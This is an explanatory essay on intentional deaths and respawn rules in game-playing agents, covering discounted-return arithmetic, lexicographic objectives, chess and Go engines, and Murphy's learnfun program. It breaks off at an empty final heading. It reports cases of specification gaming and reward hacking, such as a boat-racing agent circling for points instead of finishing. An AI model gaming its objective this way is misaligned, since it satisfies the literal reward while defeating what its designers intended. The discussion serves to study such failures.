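# Why a game-playing agent may die on purpose: respawn rules and lexicographic objectives

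## Lives, respawning and the arithmetic of dying on purpose

Many video games give the player's character a fixed number of lives. Each death takes away one life, and the character then respawns, or returns to play, at a set place. When no lives remain, the game ends instead. Designers mostly intend death as a setback, but respawning sometimes puts the character exactly where the player wants to go. Players who die on purpose for this reason call the trick a death warp. Game-playing programs have found it too, and the best-known of these is one that Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 for Nintendo games.

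Chack'n Pop, a 1983 Taito arcade game also released on Nintendo's Famicom console, has a particularly clear death warp. The character has to reach an exit at the top of a maze before time runs out. The blocks in front of the exit disappear only when the character has freed the hearts caged elsewhere in the level. *Submission #5995* (klmz, 2018) is a tool-assisted run from June 2018 that completes the Famicom version in 5 minutes 42.84 seconds. In such a run, a player works out the button presses frame by frame on an emulator (software that imitates the console) and then plays back the recording. The run's notes on TASVideos, a site that collects these recordings, describe the death warp as "a big time-saver". Dying returns the character to the starting point, sends every freed heart straight to the goal and removes the matching blocks, which saves the time the character would spend walking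 back and the hearts would spend travelling.

TASVideos' earlier run of the game took 6 minutes 55.63 seconds. A viewer in the site's discussion of that run tried dying in the first level and saved 11 frames, less than a fifth of a second. klmz's version was 4,375 frames faster than the earlier run, or about 73 seconds. Deaths do not account for all of that, as TASVideos (2021) also credits a power-up that makes the character invincible. A run on the Japanese video site Nicovideo had already come within 24 frames of klmz's time.

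Whether a death helps depends largely on what the game lets the player keep. Sethlon explains in *Death Warp Skips* that a character in Gestalt who runs out of health returns to the last save point but keeps all experience, items and story progress. In one stretch of the game, the player must collect three valves from three areas around a central room, and dying after each valve is quicker than walking back. Sethlon also describes a death that takes some planning. The player passes the save points on the way to a boss without activating them, beats the boss, collects a weapon upgrade and dies at once. The character then reappears at the last active save point, which is at the hut where the story continues.

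Similar tricks turn up in quite different games. LivinLikeLoca's *Death Warps* lists seven levels of Frogger Beyond in which dying saves time, often because a checkpoint the player has passed lies close to the goal. In a run of Rygar on TASVideos, a death after one boss fight saves about a minute. A contributor to TASVideos' *New Game Objectives* recalls that players at first avoided deaths to keep runs "kinda pure", but later accepted them for speed.

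Players also calculate whether dying saves time. On a level called Vertigo, a player who has just died can start moving before the screen has fully faded in, early enough to get past a moving hazard one cycle sooner. jocloud31, in *Vertigo IL Death Abuse Time Save*, puts the gain at 4.917 seconds and the wait between death and control at 2.233 seconds. The difference is 2.684 seconds, so the trick saves time if the player can die in less than that. jocloud31 could die in under 2 seconds, saving around three quarters of a second. The trick helps only people racing that single level.

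### When dying pays

A speedrunner's performance is measured in seconds, but most game-playing programs are judged by something else, so applying the same arithmetic to them requires a few definitions. An agent is a program that chooses actions in a game to do well by some objective. The objective is whatever its designer has built or trained it to maximize, which may differ from what the designer wants. Reward is the number the agent receives at one step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) notes that in video games the reward is commonly the change in score.

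Return is the total of rewards over time, usually after discounting. The discount factor is a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step until it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 counts as 99 if it is one step away and as 36.6 if it is a hundred steps away. A factor closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight, so *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as governing how far-sighted an agent is. Value is the return the agent can expect from a given game state onward. It depends on the agent's policy, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) defines as the rule for selecting actions in each state, so the same spot in a maze can have a higher value for a good player than for a poor one.

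With these terms the break-even condition is short. Some notation:

- V(here, n) is the value of playing on from the present position with n lives.
- V(respawn, n − 1) is the value of standing at the respawn point with one life fewer.
- d is the delay, in steps, before control returns.
- γ is the discount factor.
- c is the penalty, if any, that the objective charges for losing a life.

Dying is the better move when

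−c + γᵈ × V(respawn, n − 1) > V(here, n).

Losing a life affects this condition in two ways. The agent incurs the penalty c, which a designer may set to zero. It also drops from n lives to n − 1, so it may reach game over sooner and miss rewards it would otherwise have collected. In a long and dangerous game, the risk of missing those rewards can be enough to stop the agent from dying on purpose, even when c is zero.

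Suppose the only reward in a maze is worth 100 and is in one corner. The agent can walk there in 40 steps or get there in 15 by dying, which takes 10 steps to die and regain control of the character and 5 more to walk from the respawn point to the corner. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has lives to spare.

Walking is worth 100 × 0.99⁴⁰, or 66.9. The respawn point is worth 100 × 0.99⁵, or 95.1, and discounting that over the 10-step delay makes dying worth 86.0. Dying is therefore worth 19.1 more than walking, so the agent will die if the penalty for losing a life is zero, or even 10. It will walk only if the penalty is above 19.1.

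That threshold is specific to this maze and discount factor. If the reward in the corner is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 191, so a penalty that works in one part of a game may be far too small in another. If the discount factor is 0.999, walking is worth 96.1 and dying 98.5, and a penalty of 2.5 is enough to stop the agent from dying on purpose. With no discounting, both routes are worth exactly 100 and the agent has no reason to prefer either, because the only advantage of dying in this example is that it brings the reward sooner.

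On the last life there is no respawn, so dying leads to a terminal state, after which the agent can receive no further reward. Dying is therefore worth 0 and walking is worth 66.9, so the agent walks. The same program can look reckless with three lives and careful with one, even though its objective has not changed.

The zero an agent gets for dying on its last life is a bad outcome only when playing on is worth more than zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a theoretical study in which death ends the agent's interaction for good, shows that agents seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive. Designers sometimes give an agent a small penalty for every step to make it hurry. In the corner example, suppose the penalty is 3 per step. After discounting, the penalties for the walk total 99.3 and the reward is 66.9, for a return of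 about −32. Since that is less than zero, the agent dies even on its last life.

A milder version of this appears in Crafter, a small survival game with 22 achievements to unlock. In *CrafterDojo* (2025), an agent trained without a death penalty ended its games early once it could unlock nothing more. With a penalty coefficient of 10, it survived longer and scored higher. No warp was involved here, and most likely playing on and dying were both worth roughly nothing to the agent until the penalty made dying the worse option.

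Leike points out that an agent that loses an Atari game always gets to play the same game again, so losing only returns it to the starting state. The agent then has little incentive to explore carefully, because it can recover from any mistake. Leike contrasts this with a robot that drives off a cliff. Whether the new game makes dying on the last life attractive depends on whether the designer counts rewards from that game in the return. If the return stops at game over, dying is still worth 0. If it continues into the next game, the start of that game is another respawn point, and the same break-even condition applies.

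### Weighing a life or ranking it

Under the penalty c, enough points can make up for a lost life. People who play games often seem to put some goals strictly ahead of others instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this contrast in discussing a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled for points and never finished the course. Human players can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind and know that the race comes before the points, while the algorithm only maximises its score.

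Two standard ways to combine several goals in one objective are a weighted sum and a lexicographic ordering. A weighted sum multiplies the score on each goal by a weight and adds the results, so enough of one goal can make up for a loss in another. A lexicographic ordering lists the goals by priority and compares outcomes on the first goal where they differ, so later goals only break ties. Dictionaries order words this way, putting "azure" before "baby" because "a" comes before "b", regardless of the letters that follow.

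Suppose the agent in the maze has three lives and cares about both reward and lives left. It can walk, for a reward of 66.9 with three lives left, or die, for a reward of 86.0 with two lives left.

| How the agent compares | Walk | Die | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 10 per life | 96.9 | 106.0 | Die |
| Weighted sum, 30 per life | 156.9 | 146.0 | Walk |
| Lexicographic, lives first | 3, then 66.9 | 2, then 86.0 | Walk |
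| Lexicographic, reward first | 66.9, then 3 | 86.0, then 2 | Die |

The weight on a life has the same effect as c, so an agent maximizing a weighted sum switches from dying to walking at a weight of 19.1. An agent that ranks lives first always walks, even with a reward of a million in the corner and however long the detour. An agent that ranks reward first considers lives only when both routes are worth exactly the same, which in this maze happens only without discounting. Ranking survival second is therefore almost the same as leaving it out. A lexicographic objective protects a life only if it ranks lives above whatever the agent would gain by dying.

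### No bug required

None of the death warps described so far depends on a bug. Chack'n Pop returns the character to the start because its programmers wrote it to do so. TASVideos has separate tags for "Uses death to save time" and "Heavy glitch abuse", and another for runs in which the player could have saved time by dying but chose not to. The developers of the platform game VVVVVV included a "suicide" button so that a glitch could never leave a player stuck. A 2013 speedrun of the game on Speed Demos Archive ended with 23 deaths on the game's counter, most of them intentional.

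Some death tricks depend on a bug. In one unofficial game on TASVideos, pausing while the character dies makes the room counter underflow (it drops below its lowest value and wraps round), and the game jumps to the ending. A programmer could fix that counter without changing the respawn rule. An ordinary death warp involves no such bug, because the respawn rule itself provides the shortcut.

In agents, this kind of behaviour is usually called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A death warp does not always fit that definition. klmz wanted the fastest time and listed "Allows deaths to save time" among the aims of the run, so the deaths were consistent with what klmz intended. If a designer wants an agent to play as a careful person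 would but rewards it only for reaching the corner, the same death is specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues add that when researchers only want to know how well a learning algorithm pursues a given objective, it does not matter whether the agent used a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign.

Dharna and colleagues divide such cases, which they also call reward hacking, into those where the agent exploits a flawed reward within the game's intended mechanics and those where the environment has bugs or missing constraints. The remedy is generally to change whichever is at fault. They also say the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment together make up the task. A death warp in which every rule works as written fits best among the flawed rewards, but a designer can remove it by changing either the reward or the environment. In the maze, the agent would walk if each life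 lost carried a penalty above 19.1, or if the respawn point were far enough from the corner that dying took more than 40 steps.

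## Ordered goals in game programs: win first, then score, then time

Chess programmers were ranking goals long before video games gave players multiple lives. Checkmate ends the game, so a player should prefer it to any amount of captured material. A chess program chooses between moves by comparing a single number for each, so its designer has to build that priority into the number.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed scoring a position by adding up the values of each side's pieces and taking the difference. A queen counted 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and mobility. The king counted 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else, though Shannon remarked that "anything greater than the maximum of all other terms would do".

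To guarantee the order in every case, the constant has to meet a slightly stricter condition: it must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest totals of the other terms. Leaving the small adjustments aside, one side's pieces other than the king can be worth at most 103. If White takes the king while 102 points behind, the formula gives 98, which is lower than the 103 it gives if White is 103 points ahead and has not taken the king. A program looking a few moves ahead would never have to choose between two such positions, so 200 works in practice.

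The same rule applies to any two goals. Suppose outcomes that differ on the first goal always differ by at least g, and the second goal varies over a range R. If the first goal is multiplied by a weight W and added to the second, the sum ranks outcomes lexicographically when W × g is greater than R. An outcome that is better on the first goal gains at least W × g and loses at most R on the second. If two outcomes are equal on the first goal, the second goal determines their order. In decimal notation, 700 is likewise more than 699 because an extra hundred outweighs anything the last two digits can add.

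In the maze from the previous section, lives differ by whole numbers and returns run from 0 to 100, so any weight on lives above 100 puts lives first for every pair of routes. The threshold of 19.1 applied only to the two routes compared in that section.

### Mate scores in modern engines

Chess engines still use Shannon's method, with larger numbers. In the TalkChess forum discussion *Mate Score*, tomitank quotes the code of Stockfish 8, a version of a leading open-source engine. Being checkmated scores −32,000 plus the number of plies (moves by one side) until it happens. For the winning side, mate in three moves (five plies) is worth 31,995 and mate in four (seven plies) is worth 31,993, so a single number puts winning first and speed second.

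The imitation is exact as long as ordinary evaluations stay out of the range reserved for mates, and later versions of Stockfish cap them to keep them out. Other parts of the program also have to use the correct starting point for each range. In February 2020, Stockfish's developers fixed a bug in code meant to prevent false announcements of mate. The code used a constant that, "counterintuitively", also covered wins found in endgame tables, according to Joost VandeVondele's note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200215-1410*.

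The constant can also be too large. A 16-bit integer cannot go below −32,768, and subtracting one more wraps it round to 32,767, which would turn a lost position into a won one. The Chessprogramming wiki therefore suggests half the limit, −16,384, roughly equal to being 16 queens down. Floating-point numbers keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, a billion plus one is stored as a billion, so a tie-breaker worth one point is lost.

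### Tablebases: the result before the distance

An endgame tablebase stores the exact result, with perfect play, of every position with only a few pieces left. Ronald de Man published one called Syzygy in 2013. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, it has two sets of files. One gives win, draw or loss, and engines consult it while searching ahead. The other, used for the position actually on the board, gives the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which resets the count towards a draw under chess's fifty-move rule. According to python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, except those where castling is still possible. Lichess has since put a large subset of eight-piece positions online.

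Distance would be a poor goal by itself, because a program that only minimized the distance to the next capture could throw away a won game by capturing the wrong piece. The result has to come first, and *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, describes how the engine enforces this order. If the position on the board is in the tables, Stockfish first discards every move that would give up the win or the draw. It then searches only the remaining moves for the shortest mate, so no advantage at this stage can bring back a discarded move.

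When Stockfish reaches tablebase positions only deeper in its search, it again uses a large constant to score a win. Its FAQ gives the value of a tablebase win as 200.00 pawns, minus 0.01 pawns for each ply needed to reach the tablebase position. A score of 199.50 therefore means that the engine can force a won tablebase position in 50 plies.

The strict filter works well because a tablebase has only three possible results and many moves share the same one. Shannon had already distinguished an exact evaluation, which has three values, from an approximate one, whose values are more or less continuous. Stockfish's ordinary evaluation is approximate, scaled so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning. If the engine kept only the moves with the highest estimate, it would usually keep just one, and a second goal would have no effect.

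### Rankings in a competition

The General Video Game AI competition, first held in 2014, tests programs on games their programmers have not seen. According to *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the organisers rank the entries for each game by victory rate, using score to break ties and then game length to break any that remain. Adding a large constant to the score for each win would be an awkward substitute, because each game has its own scoring rules and a constant big enough for one game could be too small for another. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (2019) applied a similar ranking to 28 games, with average score breaking ties between agents that had won equally often.

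The strict order holds only within one game. The organisers award 25 points for first place in each game, 18 for second, 15 for third and so on down to 1 for tenth, and add up the points across games. Suppose entrants A and B take the top two places in three games, playing each game 50 times. A wins 26 times and B 25 times in each of two games, but B wins every play of the third and A wins none. A finishes ahead by 68 points to 61, despite having 52 wins to B's 100.

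An entrant's objective can also differ from the organisers' ranking. The ranking puts winning first, but one sample program supplied with the competition does not optimise for it directly. The program looks one step ahead and chooses the action that best raises the score while bringing its character closer to other characters and to portals.

### A little score in Go

In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50, so a program that maximizes only its chance of winning has no reason to prefer the larger margin. KataGo, which learned Go by playing against itself, also takes the margin into account. Wu added this to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019).

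KataGo counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1, then adds a score term:

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the program's neural network predicts at the start of each search, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards. The arctangent flattens out, so the score term stays between −c and c. Wu wanted to reward likely score improvements without giving the program much reason to chase large but improbable ones.

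If the result is certain, this number puts winning strictly first. With c at 0.4, every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6. But the program chooses between moves with uncertain results by maximizing the expected sum. Suppose it predicts a 20-point win on a 19 × 19 board and is considering two moves.

| Move | Possible results | Win or loss | Score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
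| Safe | Wins by 1 for certain | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Risky | Wins by 39 (90%) or loses by 1 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The risky move has the higher total, so a program following this formula accepts a one-in-ten chance of losing for a bigger margin. A program that ranked the chance of winning strictly first would choose the safe move. KataGo's objective is therefore a weighted sum, even though it ranks finished games the way a lexicographic ordering would. A smaller c would make such trades rarer but could not rule them out, because two moves' chances of winning can differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In the earlier rule, this means that g is zero and no weight is large enough to prevent them.

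### Why one number can fail

With continuous quantities, the difficulty goes beyond choosing the weight. Economists faced it when they asked which preferences a numerical scale can represent. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, trace that question to Gérard Debreu's pioneering work of the 1950s. Peter Fishburn surveyed the subject in 1974 in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules*. The standard argument is by contradiction.

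Let each outcome be a pair (x, y), where x and y can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, and compare outcomes on x first. Suppose some function u maps each pair to a real number and preserves the order.

1. For any fixed x, the outcome (x, 1) beats (x, 0). So u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and there is a gap between the two numbers.
2. Take a larger first value, x′. Then (x′, 0) beats (x, 1), so the whole gap for x′ lies above the gap for x. Gaps for different values of x never overlap.
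3. Every gap contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of two whole numbers. Choose one from each gap. Since the gaps do not overlap, each x has a different rational number.
4. The rational numbers can be arranged in an endless list. The real numbers from 0 to 1 cannot, as Georg Cantor proved. There are too few rational numbers to give each x its own, so u cannot exist.

The argument rules out every function, not only weighted sums. The obstacle is the order of the pairs, not their number. A square contains as many points as a line, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out, but no mapping from the square to the line preserves the lexicographic order.

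If the first goal takes only whole-number values, as lives do, step 4 no longer produces a contradiction, and a single number can represent both goals even if the score has no upper limit. For a score s of zero or more, one such number is lives + s/(1 + s), because the second term never reaches 1. This formula ranks outcomes correctly when they are certain but can badly distort the choice between gambles. With lives equal, a certain score of 1 adds 0.5, while an even chance of 1,000 or nothing adds an average of 0.4995, so an agent maximizing the expected value would take the single point.

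### The axiom that gives way

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choosing between gambles, rests on four axioms set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires that an agent can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, requires that for any three gambles ranked best, middle and worst, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

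A lexicographic ordering breaks continuity. Suppose an agent ranks keeping its lives first and reward second. The best outcome is to keep every life and collect 100, the middle one is to keep every life and collect 50, and the worst is to lose a life. A gamble between the best and the worst is worse than a certain 50 if there is any chance of losing a life, even one in a million, and better if the chance is zero. Continuity requires some probability at which the gamble and the certain 50 are equally good, and there is none. Shakerinava and colleagues use essentially this argument for an outcome so unsafe that no gain can compensate for any chance of it.

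Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by a list of expected utilities, compared lexicographically. Blume and colleagues note that the list never needs more than n − 1 entries when there are n possible outcomes. They give an example from finance in which an investor first minimizes the probability of ruin and then, among equally safe options, maximizes expected wealth. A very careful game player would follow the same rule, first minimizing the probability of game over and then maximizing expected points.

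Economists usually assume that enough of one good can make up for losing some of another. Blume and colleagues also report the opposing view that economists assume continuity more because it is mathematically convenient than because it describes how people behave. A game-playing agent that strictly ranks its chance of winning above its score would give up any number of points to raise that chance by one in a billion. A weighted sum avoids this by letting the agent trade one goal against another. Designers who cannot accept such trades have to keep the goals separate, as Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) do in the learning algorithms of *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

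### What the list leaves out

An ordered objective ranks the listed goals and gives no weight to anything else. Stockfish's mate score depends on the number of plies and not on material, so the engine will sacrifice its queen to mate one move sooner. In the General Video Game AI competition, programs can read their character's health points, but the ranking does not count them. Two entrants with the same wins, scores and game lengths tie even if one always finishes at full health and the other barely survives.

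An agent may also give up a life to save time. Suppose that reaching the corner of the maze wins the game and scores 100, and that the agent ranks winning first, score second and a quick finish third. Walking and dying both lead to a win with 100 points, but walking takes 40 steps and dying takes 15, so the agent dies. Adding lives as a fourth goal would not change this, because the agent would compare lives only if the first three goals were tied. The same applies when a program creates the ranking itself, as Murphy's did from the bytes of a game's memory.

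## 2013: inferring what winning means from a game's memory

Murphy's program analysed a recording of a person playing a Nintendo game, looked for numbers in the console's memory that went up during play, and treated raising those numbers as winning. Nobody gave it a list of goals or any information about the rules, and it ignored the picture and sound.

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes two programs. The first, learnfun, derives an objective from the recording, and the second, playfun, searches for button presses that do well by that objective. The paper appeared on 1 April in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013*, from a joke conference at Carnegie Mellon University, so Murphy added a disclaimer: "This work is 100% real." Murphy wanted a method simple enough to need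 no adjustment from game to game, and reports in the abstract of a talk from the same year that it worked on dozens of games without modification.

### From button presses to memories

The Nintendo Entertainment System has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255. Because space is so limited, games usually keep each important value, such as the number of lives or the character's position, at a fixed address. A program can therefore compare two moments in a game by comparing the values at each address.

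The recording contains only button presses, one set for each of the 60 frames per second. An emulator given the same presses always produces the same game, so learnfun can replay them and copy the whole memory after every frame. It skips everything before the first button press, when the memory still holds start-up values. *Learnfun & Playfun*, the instructions Murphy wrote as Tom 7 (2013), suggests recording a few thousand frames and keeping the play simple. The recording for Super Mario Bros. had 4,000 frames, a little over a minute of play. Learnfun also cuts the button presses into ten-frame chunks and counts how often each chunk occurs. Playfun later builds its own play from these chunks.

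Murphy assumes that winning always means some value going up, such as the score, the level number or the character's position. But a single byte can go down even as the player progresses. Super Mario Bros. groups its levels into worlds, and a player who finishes level 1-4 goes on to 2-1, so the level number drops from 4 to 1. If the program compares worlds first and levels second, 2-1 counts as higher than 1-4. The same kind of comparison works for a score that is too large for one byte and is stored across several.

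The bytes in a comparison need not be related. Murphy's example is an ordering by world first, then lives, then the low byte of the score. The program learnfun has to find orderings that fit the recording without any information about what the bytes mean.

### Valid, tight and maximal orderings

An ordering in learnfun is a list of memory addresses, with the most important first. The program compares memories lexicographically by the bytes at those addresses, and a higher byte makes a memory larger. Murphy defines three properties that an ordering should have:

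- It is valid if each memory in the recording is at least as large as the one before.
- It is tight if every address in the list decides at least one comparison. For each address, there must be two consecutive memories that are equal at all the earlier addresses, with the later memory larger at this one.
- It is maximal if no further address can go on the end of the list while keeping the ordering valid and tight.

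An empty list is valid because it makes all memories equal, but it gives the search no goal, so Murphy asks for a maximal ordering. Without the tightness rule, a maximal ordering would have to include every byte that never changes. Such bytes could go anywhere in a valid ordering without affecting any comparison, so ten of them at the end of a list could be arranged in 3,628,800 equivalent ways.

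Tightness also limits the length of the list. Each new address must distinguish at least one pair of consecutive memories that were equal at all earlier addresses, so an ordering over n memories can contain at most n − 1 addresses.

### Building an ordering

The program builds each ordering from the top down:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Find all pairs of consecutive memories that are equal at every address in the list. At the start, this means all pairs.
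3. Among the addresses not yet in the list, discard any whose value falls in one of those pairs.
4. Discard any whose value never rises in those pairs.
5. If any addresses remain, choose one at random, add it to the end of the list and return to step 2. If none remain, stop.

Step 3 keeps the ordering valid and step 4 keeps it tight. The program only needs to compare consecutive memories, because if each is at least as large as the one before, it is also at least as large as all the earlier ones.

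Suppose a recording has four memories and a game uses four bytes.

| Memory | World | Level | Position | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

At the start, all three consecutive pairs are tied. Level falls from 2 to 1 between memories 3 and 4, and position falls from 9 to 0 between memories 2 and 3, so neither can come first. World rises once and never falls, so it must come first.

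World separates memories 3 and 4, so the fall in level between them no longer matters. Two pairs remain tied. Level rises between memories 2 and 3 and can come second. Position falls between those two memories, so it must come after level.

Only memories 1 and 2 are still tied. Position rises from 5 to 9 between them, so it takes third place and breaks the last tie. The resulting order is world, level, position, which is probably how a person would have ranked them.

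### Why lives drop out

The byte that stores lives stays at 3 throughout the recording. In every round, it passes step 3 because it never falls, but fails step 4 because it never rises, so the program cannot include it in any ordering.

For a person who avoids every enemy, keeping three lives may be the main achievement of the recording, but learnfun cannot detect it because the number of lives stays the same. This follows from Murphy's definitions, although Murphy does not draw the conclusion. In explaining why Mario jumped into a pit, Murphy says only that "lives aren't included in the objective function".

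Recording a death would not help. The lives byte would fall but never rise, so learnfun would still exclude it. The death could also remove a useful ordering. If a character at position 9 dies and respawns at position 0 of the same level, position falls while world and level stay the same, so learnfun can no longer place position after them in an ordering for the whole recording. In a game that counts deaths instead of lives, the counter would rise with each death, and learnfun could include it as a sign of progress.

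Lives can enter an ordering if the player gains one. Suppose the lives byte in the example goes from 3 to 4 between memories 2 and 3. World and lives can now both come first, and the random choices lead to four possible orderings:

- world, level, position
- world, lives, position
- lives, world, position
- lives, position

If every choice is equally likely, each of these has a one in four probability. Two of the four put lives first, so whether the objective protects a life depends first on a single extra life in the recording and then on chance.

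Murphy's paper prints one ordering that learnfun derived from the whole Super Mario Bros. recording. It lists 43 addresses. The 32nd, address 1882, holds the number of lives, according to doppelganger and McFadden's *SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, an annotated version of the game's code, and Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./RAM map*. By the tightness rule, this byte must have risen at least once in the recording. Murphy does not explain the rise. It could have come from an extra life, or from the game setting the starting number of lives, if that happened after the first button press.

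Murphy gives a different address for lives, 1879, which doppelganger and McFadden label as a flag for resetting the game's timer. Anyone who looked for lives at that address in the ordering would have missed them. The remark about lives is therefore not quite right for this ordering, but ranking 32nd gives lives little protection, because they affect a comparison only if the 31 bytes above them are all equal.

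Those bytes show how far the ordering is from anything a player would write down.

| Place in the ordering | Address | What the byte stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | Part of a pointer to the level's layout |
| 2 | 57 | Type of power-up |
| 32 | 1882 | Lives |
| 33 | 1888 | Level |
| 40 to 42 | 2009 to 2011 | Three digits of the high score |

Another 18 of the 43 addresses are in a range that Data Crystal labels "Current tile", which records the blocks around the player. The world number is not among the 43. Mario reached level 1-2 about three quarters of the way through the recording, so the world number most likely never rose, and the tightness rule excluded it as it would exclude an unchanging number of lives.

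A programmer who knows the game can avoid all this by writing the objective by hand. In the TASVideos forum thread *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, Patashu compares Murphy's system with BisqBot, an earlier program for Super Mario Bros. BisqBot's programmer had to specify that moving right and collecting power-ups were good and that dying was bad. Murphy's method needed no such list, but it also gave the programmer no way to specify that dying was bad. Another user pointed out that BisqBot had got through several worlds, while Murphy's program had reached only level 1-3.

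### Slicing the recording

Murphy found that a single ordering "simply does not work". Because the choices are random, the program might produce an ordering that contains only the high byte of the score, which rises once in the whole recording. Useful values also sometimes fall, as Mario's position does when the player backs away from an obstacle. If Mario steps back even once while the world and level stay the same, no ordering for the whole recording can include his position unless a byte placed above it rises at the same moment.

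Murphy solves this by running the algorithm on many different selections of frames. Suppose Mario's position in four successive memories is 5, 9, 8 and 12. The algorithm excludes position because it falls from 9 to 8. If the program takes every second memory instead, it gets either 5 and 8 or 9 and 12, and position rises in both.

| Frames selected | Memories, if the recording has 4,000 | Orderings |
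|---|---|---|
| The whole recording | 4,000 | 50 |
| Each tenth of it | 400 | 3 for each tenth |
| Every 100th frame | 40 | Several, with ten starting points |
| Every 250th frame | 16 | Several, with ten starting points |
| Every 1,000th frame | 4 | One for each of ten starting points |

The whole recording suits values that never fall during normal play, such as the score. The tenths of the recording are meant to catch parts of a game with unusual goals, such as a swimming level. The widely spaced frames pick up values that grow slowly despite brief falls. At the widest spacing, an ordering can contain at most three bytes because it has only four memories to separate.

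Murphy judged the orderings from graphs before seeing how well the program played. He called the printed ordering, which came from the whole recording, "not a great objective function". Its value stayed flat for long stretches and rose most smoothly between levels, when the game ignores the player's input and timers are probably counting up. Orderings made from each tenth of the recording mostly rose within that tenth, but many dropped back to zero when Mario reached level 1-2. Those based on every 100th frame looked best, rising steadily over the whole recording but with a lot of noise from one frame to the next.

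### Weighting the orderings

An ordering that is valid for one slice of the recording may do badly on the rest, so learnfun gives each ordering a weight. The weighting requires a measure of how far a memory has progressed according to an ordering, which Murphy calls the value fraction.

To calculate a memory's value fraction, the program first reads the ordering's bytes from every memory in the recording. It sorts the results from smallest to largest, removes duplicates and numbers them from 0. The value fraction is the memory's number divided by the number of distinct values. If a memory seen later in play falls between two of these values, it gets the higher one's number, and if it is larger than all of them, its value fraction is 1.

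The weight is the value fraction of the last memory minus that of the first. If the result is negative, learnfun sets the weight to 0, so the ordering has no effect.

In the four-memory example, the ordering of world, level and position has four distinct values. Their value fractions are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the weight, which is the last fraction minus the first, is 0.75. Suppose instead that learnfun uses only the last two memories. World and position both rise between them, so the random choice may produce an ordering that contains position alone. Over the whole recording, position goes 5, 9, 0, 3, and its value fractions are 0.5, 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The last minus the first is −0.25, so the program gives this ordering a weight of 0.

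The formula also gives less weight to very coarse orderings. If the high byte of the score rises once, it has two distinct values, and its weight is 0.5. An ordering that rises steadily through 1,000 values has a weight of 0.999.

Nothing between the first and last memories affects the weight, so an ordering that swings up and down can get the same weight as one that climbs steadily, if both start and finish at the same value fractions. Murphy suggested instead measuring how far each ordering deviates from a straight upward line.

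A value can also rise steadily without good play. Frame counters and the pointer that tracks the game's music keep advancing even when the character stands still. Patashu proposed giving less weight to values that rise whatever the player does, but then objected that such a counter might stop while the character is dying. That would make it a useful warning, and a recording with few or no deaths would not reveal this.

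### A bug in the weights

While writing the paper, Murphy found that the program calculated the weights incorrectly. The code added up the change in value fraction from each memory to the next. The intermediate values cancel, so the total should have been the last value fraction minus the first. But the code began one step too early, from a nonexistent memory with a value fraction of 0. It therefore counted the first value fraction as a gain, which made the weight equal to the last value fraction alone.

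In the example, the position-only ordering would have received a weight of 0.25 instead of 0. The error is largest for orderings that start high and stay there. An ordering with a value fraction of 0.9 at both the start and end of the recording shows no progress and should have a weight of 0, but the faulty code gave it 0.9.

Murphy had spent about six weekends trying to get Mario past a ledge with coins in level 1-2, mainly by changing the search. One run with the faulty weights took about a thousand hours of processor time. In that run, Mario collected the coins, stayed on the ledge until time ran out, lost all his lives, started again and returned to the same place. With the repaired weights, he collected the coins, jumped back down almost at once and finished the level on the first attempt. Murphy tried the level about three times with the newest version, and Mario completed it every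 time.

There were only three attempts, but correcting one line of arithmetic changed the behaviour greatly. Murphy concluded that a simpler search might be enough and that the orderings and their weights needed more work. The correction could not add a goal that the orderings lacked, and in the same run Mario jumped into a pit at the start of level 1-3.

Learnfun cannot represent some goals, whatever weights it uses. In The Karate Kid, the player wins a fight by reducing the opponent's health, but learnfun counts only rising values as progress. Murphy considered letting each address in an ordering have its own direction, so that a falling byte could also count. This risks letting almost any short recording fit many orderings that have nothing to do with winning.

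### Combining the orderings by vote

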